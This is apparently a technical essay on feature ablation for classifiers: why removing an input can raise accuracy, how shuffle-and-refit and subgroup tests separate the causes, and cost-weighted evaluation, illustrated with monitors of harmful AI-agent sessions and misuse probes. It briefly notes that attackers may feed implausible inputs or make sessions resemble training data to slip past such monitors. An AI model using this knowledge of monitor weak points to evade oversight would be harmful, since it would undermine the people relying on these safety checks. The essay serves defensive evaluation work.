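Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point. Accuracy fell 11 points for people wearing both items and rose 26 points for people wearing only earrings. The overall change depends on how common each group is. If all four groups were equally common in use and accuracy within each stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 73.3% with the input and 77.6% without it, so removing it would raise accuracy by about four points.

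A third dataset, used to detect toxic comments, is closer to risk classification. The spurious inputs were 17 identity words, such as "gay". Removing them lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on the harmless ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones, so a moderator would get fewer false alarms but miss many more toxic comments. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic only because of the identity word and that some of the labels are biased, so the theorem explains only part of this loss.

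### When a large model relies on the wrong input

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, give a case in which removal clearly helps. They trained networks to classify hair colour in photos where most blond people were female. The error on the group where a model did worst was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones, even though average error improved with size. They had given small groups extra weight in training, but this protected those groups only when the model was small.

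Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 3,000 artificial training cases. The spurious inputs agreed with the label in 90% of cases and contained much less noise than the genuine ones. A small model had the lowest error on the worst group, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero, increasing model size no longer raised the error on the worst group, and a large model had the lowest error.

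Their explanation is that a large model can fit every training case by memorising those that its general rule gets wrong, and that training favours rules that leave few cases to memorise. In the artificial data, a rule based on the spurious inputs is wrong for the 300 cases in which they disagree with the label. The genuine inputs are noisy, so even the best rule based on them is wrong for about 480 cases, or 16%. Training therefore favours the spurious rule, which fails on new cases from the minority. If the spurious inputs agreed with the label only half the time, that rule would leave 1,500 cases to memorise, and training would favour the genuine rule instead. In the experiments, making the model larger did no harm when the groups were balanced in this way.

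Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a linear classifier under extreme conditions. When the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1 and the spurious input is almost free of noise, a classifier with enough extra inputs to memorise its training cases is wrong on at least two-thirds of cases in its worst group. Without the extra inputs, its error rate on the worst group can be below a quarter.

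The two papers are compatible because they concern different data and different measures. Khani and Liang's result applies when there are few labelled cases relative to the number of inputs, and the spurious input fills gaps in what the training cases cover. Removing it can then raise or lower the average error, and on one of their image datasets the difference shrank as they added training cases. The result of Sagawa and colleagues applies when a model can memorise its training data, the spurious input is right for a large majority, and the genuine inputs are noisier. Removing the spurious input then helps the minority, as it did for the people wearing only earrings, but may lower average accuracy.

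Neither result is very relevant to a four-input monitor trained on thousands of varied sessions, because it can't memorise them and its data has no large gaps. The two-cue calculation is a better guide for that monitor, and whether removal helps depends on how often the relation changes in use. A probe with 3,584 weights trained on 1,000 labelled prompts can fit every prompt exactly, so both results may apply to it. A removal could lower the probe's average accuracy while greatly improving its detection of a rare kind of attack, and the evaluator would notice the improvement only by measuring each kind separately.

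## Telling the causes apart and deciding whether to drop the input

When accuracy rises after an input is removed, the evaluator usually doesn't know why. Changing the data, the learner or the test set affects the gain differently depending on its cause, so a few extra runs can rule out most of the possible causes. The table shows how each change should affect the gain under each cause. The last column is for shuffle-and-refit, which means shuffling the input's values across cases in both the training and test data, then retraining the model.

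| Cause of the gain | More training data | Stronger regularisation | Different learner | Shifted test set | Results by subgroup | Shuffle-and-refit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No trend | No trend | Often vanishes | Often vanishes | No pattern | Could match either version |
| Changed label | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gain only where labels changed | At or below the full version, with the original labels |
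| Moved threshold | May stay | Changes as scores shrink | Depends on its score scale | Depends on the share of attacks | Attacked and benign sessions move in opposite directions | Matches the dropped version |
| Estimation cost | Shrinks towards zero | Shrinks | Small in boosted trees | About the same | Spread over borderline cases | Matches the full version |
| Double counting | Stays | Little change | Vanishes in logistic regression | About the same | Gain where the copied evidence conflicts with the rest | Matches the dropped version |
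| Misleading input | Stays | Usually stays | Usually stays | Depends on how often the relation changes | Gain where the relation changed, loss elsewhere | Matches the dropped version |

It makes sense to deal with chance, a changed label and a moved threshold first, because they have more direct checks: new test cases for chance, saved original labels for a changed label, and matched false-alarm rates for a moved threshold.

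The evaluator can test the effect of more training data without collecting any, by training both versions on a quarter of the training set, then half, then all of it, and checking whether the gain shrinks. In Trunk's model, removing 20 useless inputs raises accuracy by about 2.2 points with 100 training sessions and 0.5 points with 500. In the naive Bayes example, removing the copied input raises accuracy by five points however many sessions there are. Stronger regularisation is a quicker test but less conclusive, because a heavy enough penalty also reduces the influence of a misleading input.

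If dropping the input still raises accuracy with more data, trying a different learner can show whether the input was being double counted or was misleading. Logistic regression doesn't count a copied input twice, but it would still follow a cue that was right 90% of the time in training. If the input is misleading, dropping it should also lower accuracy on cases that resemble the training data.

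Subgroup results need some care because gaps in the training data can also produce gains in one group and losses in another. Khani and Liang give an example where the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious input is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model without it predicts 2z₁. Removing s raises the error from 0 to 2 when only z₂ is 1, and lowers it from 4 to 2 when only z₃ is 1. The relation between s and the other inputs never changed, and more varied training cases would fix both errors.

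### Shuffle-and-refit

Suppose the full model is 78% accurate and the version without the input is 81% accurate. Dropping the input removed both the information its values gave about each case and a column that the learner had to handle. Shuffle-and-refit removes only the information. Hooker and Mentch, who call the method permute-and-relearn, point out that it keeps the number of inputs the same, so settings that depend on that number don't change.

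If the shuffled version scores 81%, the column's content lowered accuracy, because the model does as well with a meaningless column as with none. If it scores 78%, having an extra column lowered accuracy, because replacing the real values with meaningless ones made no difference. A score in between splits the three-point difference between the two causes.

| Accuracy of the shuffled version | Effect of the extra column (shuffled − dropped) | Effect of the content (full − shuffled) |
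|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0 | −3 |
| 80% | −1 | −2 |
| 78% | −3 | 0 |
| 76% | −5 | +2 |

In the last row, the input is useful, but errors in estimating its weight reduce accuracy more than its information improves it. Better regularisation or more training data might then help more than dropping the input.

An input whose content lowers accuracy may still be useful. In the earlier nearest-mean example, dropping the highly variable input B raised accuracy from about 69% to 84%, but rescaling it would have worked slightly better. Shuffling B makes its average the same in both classes, so B no longer affects the refitted classifier, which also scores 84%. The shuffling test shows that B's content lowered accuracy, but not that rescaling B would fix the problem.

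The inference also depends on the learner. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no difference in a random forest's test accuracy between removing one input and shuffling it. Trees mostly ignore a single noise column, so the two scores will nearly always match in a forest. A gap appeared with three or more shuffled inputs, because a split must use noise if all the inputs it can choose from are noise.

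Adding a meaningless column can improve a model. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, added up to 250 columns of random numbers to data with five genuine inputs and 100 training cases, then averaged the predictions of many trees. When the genuine inputs explained very little of the outcome, the error kept falling as they added noise, and with about 25 noise columns the model outperformed the best-tuned random forest trained on the original inputs. When the genuine inputs explained more, the error fell up to about 50 noise columns and then began to rise. Trees sometimes split on a noise column instead of a genuine input, which reduces the influence of each genuine input much as a penalty on large weights does. If a model with an input shuffled beats one with that input dropped, the reason may therefore be only that both needed more regularisation.

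Shuffling also breaks the input's correlation with the other inputs, so the shuffled column may not affect the model in the same way as the original. Mentch and Zhou tested this with noise columns that each had a correlation of 0.7 with a genuine input. When they replaced these columns with independent noise and refitted the model, the original columns often came out as important in a significance test, although they added no information about the outcome.

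One remedy is to shuffle the input conditionally and then refit. Comparing the results of refitting after plain and conditional shuffling can help identify double counting. In the naive Bayes example, dropping the copied input raises accuracy from 75% to 80%. Plain shuffling turns the copy into noise, which naive Bayes ignores, so accuracy also rises to 80%. Conditional shuffling leaves the copy unchanged, so accuracy stays at 75%. If an input were misleading but not a copy, accuracy after either kind of shuffling would be about the same as after dropping it.

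Finally, the evaluator is comparing three scores, each with its own sampling error. By the earlier formula, telling 78% from 81% reliably takes about 1,400 unrelated test calls if the versions disagree on 16% of them. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the random variation from shuffling, but it doesn't add test calls.

### When higher accuracy means a worse monitor

Even a real gain with a known cause may not be worth having. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test sessions are harmful.

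| | With the input | Without it | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 140 | 220 | 400 |

Dropping the input raises accuracy by 3.4 points and raises F1, but the monitor then misses six more harmful sessions, though it also gives 40 fewer false alarms. Dropping it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 40/6, or about 6.7, times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than twice as bad, the company would do better with no monitor. Accuracy counts every error equally, so having no monitor gives the highest accuracy.

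Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, treat accuracy as a special case of net benefit, a score that allows for unequal costs. If a miss costs as much as r false alarms,

net benefit = (attacks caught − false alarms / r) / sessions.

At a cost ratio of r = 20, the full version is worth 16 − 60/20 = 13 caught attacks per 1,000 sessions, and the smaller version is worth 10 − 20/20 = 9. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is 1/(1 + r), or 4.8%. Both versions should use the threshold that suits the cost ratio before they are compared, because a stricter threshold on the full version might match the smaller version's 20 false alarms with fewer than ten misses.

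Few companies know r exactly, but they often don't need to. A company that thinks a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the input, because the full version does better throughout that range. Even so, accuracy remains popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common score at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers.

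Kramár and colleagues evaluated Gemini's misuse probes with a weight of 5 on the share of attacks missed, 50 on the share of ordinary traffic wrongly flagged, and 2 on the share of harmless security questions wrongly flagged. The weights apply to rates, not counts, so one false alarm on ordinary traffic doesn't necessarily count ten times as much as one miss. In the 1,000-session example, each miss adds 5/20 = 0.25 to the weighted total and each false alarm on ordinary traffic adds 50/980 = 0.051, so a miss counts as much as about 4.9 false alarms. With one attack per 100,000 sessions, the same weights make a miss count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. Evaluators who use weights like these should therefore calculate how many false alarms equal one miss at the attack rate they expect in use.

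A classifier can have a low weighted error and still miss most attacks of one kind. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a weighted error of 3.5% but missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Another had a weighted error of 4.5% and missed 0.0% of those attacks, though it wrongly flagged 6.5% of long harmless prompts.

Instead of giving misses a weight, a test can set a limit on them. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) sets one for a classifier that separates human web users, simple bots and AI agents by their mouse and keyboard behaviour. Starting from 17 inputs, it repeatedly removes the one that matters least to average F1, but only if the classifier still detects every agent. Two inputs, the rate of mouse events and the variation in click length, are enough to meet that limit, although average F1 falls from 0.987 to 0.904. The limit protects the detection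 rate when an overall score might not. But the paper measures detection on the same held-out data it uses to choose the inputs, so the perfect detection rate is partly a result of selection. Even on fresh data, catching 300 out of 300 attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

### Inputs that matter only in rare cases

Removing an input can leave every decision on the test set unchanged and still change decisions on cases outside it. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured this gap for a small decision tree that classifies handwritten digits. Each image is divided into sixteen blocks, each with one of four levels of ink. Simas kept the tree fixed and looked for the smallest set of blocks that still determined all its predictions.

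On the 510 distinct held-out images, eleven of the sixteen blocks were enough to determine the predictions, and five different sets of eleven worked. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) permitted combinations, fifteen were needed, and only one block could be dropped. The set of fifteen adds four blocks to one of the sets of eleven. For each of these four, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions.

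The test images allowed more removals because they lacked many combinations of input values. Simas's simplest example is a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors that each read 0 or 1. It brakes if both read 0, steers if only the second reads 1, and otherwise continues. If the logs contain only cases where the sensors agree, either sensor alone determines the action and the other looks unnecessary, but the controller needs both once the sensors can disagree.

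Simas could check billions of combinations because the tree has only 121 leaves, each covering a block of possible input values. A removal fails if two leaves with different predictions could look identical on the remaining inputs, so each check compares at most 7,260 pairs of leaves. For an arbitrary program, Simas proves that checking even one removal is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

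The digit result concerns the tree's own predictions, not the correct answers. The tree is right on only 76.7% of the held-out images, so preserving its predictions also preserves its mistakes. Some of the permitted combinations are also implausible as handwriting, but an attacker may well give a risk classifier implausible combinations.

A test set can also easily miss rare cases by chance. If an input matters only in a combination that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a test set of 2,000 sessions has an 82% chance of containing no example, and removing the input will appear not to reduce accuracy. An evaluator should search for such cases by constructing sessions that differ only in that input and checking where the decision changes.

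In a logistic regression, this takes only arithmetic. The argument hash in the four-input monitor has a weight of 0.2, so fixing it at 0.5 moves the total by at most 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, that can change the decision only for sessions whose new score is between 0.475 and 0.525. Fixing the outbound-call input at its average of 0.3 lowers the total by 1.05 in every session that made an outbound call. Those that scored between 0.50 and 0.74 would no longer raise an alarm, including the example session, which falls from 0.73 to 0.49. These figures assume the model's weights stay the same. If the model is refitted, the evaluator would compare the two versions' decisions over the same range of inputs.

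### Alternatives to dropping the input

Dropping an input makes most sense when it adds nothing, takes money or effort to collect and has no role in rare cases. To choose among overlapping inputs, Zhou and colleagues suggest removing the whole correlated group and then adding back one input at a time. When dropping a spurious input lowers accuracy, Khani and Liang recover most of the loss by using the full model to label extra unlabelled cases, then training the smaller model on those labels too. In their experiments, the smaller model was about as accurate on average as the full model, and changing the spurious input could no longer affect its predictions.

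If the input is informative but noisy, measuring it better may work better than dropping it. In the earlier example, measurement noise raised the error of a content score from 15.9% to 24.0%. Averaging four measurements with independent errors would cut the noise variance to a quarter and bring the error down to 18.6%. Averaging doesn't help if the measurements share an error, as they would if a tool truncated the text before the measurements were taken.

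Reducing an input's weight makes sense when the input has become less reliable but is still related to risk in the same direction. In the earlier example of a score that became noisier after training, reducing its weight lowered the error to 15.1%. That is only slightly better than the 15.9% from dropping the score, and the developer needs labelled cases from actual use to choose the weight.

The monitor could also use the input only where it is reliable. The earlier cue is right 90% of the time in sessions that resemble the training data and 30% of the time in the rest. If half of all sessions are of each kind, using the cue everywhere gives an accuracy of 60%, and dropping it gives 80%. Using it only in the sessions that resemble the training data gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%. This works only if the monitor can tell the two kinds apart, and an attacker might learn to make a session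 resemble the training data.

Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement to save money. A probe classifies the clear cases, and a prompt goes to a language model only if the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower measured error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. A developer could likewise compute an expensive input only for borderline sessions.

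Some inputs belong in a separate rule, especially if they measure how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept data exposure for a similar reason, even though removing it raised next-state accuracy. Asthma in the pneumonia model is another candidate for a separate rule, since a hospital can require a doctor to review every patient with asthma, whatever the model's score.

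A rule adds its own false alarms, which the evaluator can weigh against misses like any others. Suppose that in the 1,000-session example, a rule based on the dropped input catches three of the ten missed sessions and adds five false alarms. The smaller monitor plus the rule then catches 13 sessions with 25 false alarms. This combination is better than the full version as long as a miss is less than 35/3 (about 11.7) times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the full version is still better.

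It's usually worth recording the input even if the monitor no longer uses it, because without those records nobody can check later whether dropping it was a mistake.

### What a published ablation should report

A reader should be able to check the claimed gain and repeat the decision with different costs. That requires the following:

- **Removal.** How the researchers removed the input, and whether they retuned and retrained both versions.
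- **Labels.** Every quantity that determines the label, and whether the removal changed any labels. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* goes further and rescores its detectors under three definitions of an attack, the widest of which counts every session that loaded malicious material, even if the agent never used it.
- **Data.** How the researchers grouped and split the cases, how many independent groups and attacks the test set contains, and which data they used to choose the removal.
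- **All removals tried.** The results for every input or group, including those that showed no gain, as Yu and colleagues give for their detector.
- **Errors.** The rule for setting the threshold, and the numbers of attacks caught and false alarms for each version, so that readers can apply their own cost ratio.
- **Uncertainty.** A confidence interval for the difference between the versions, calculated by resampling whole sessions or larger groups where cases are related.
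- **Subgroups.** The same counts for each kind of attack and each important kind of harmless traffic.
- **Shortcuts.** Checks that the data don't give the answer away. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, retrains its models on randomly shuffled labels to see whether they can still predict anything. A model that used only word frequencies had perfect held-out scores, but the paper doesn't rely on it because it failed the shortcut checks.
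- **Cause.** The result of at least one test that could have contradicted the proposed explanation, such as the shuffle-and-refit score.

The paper should also report, separately for attacks and harmless cases, how many cases both versions got right, how many neither got right, and how many each version got right that the other got wrong. These eight numbers take up little space and let a reader calculate each version's accuracy, recall and false-alarm rate, and compare the two versions with McNemar's test.
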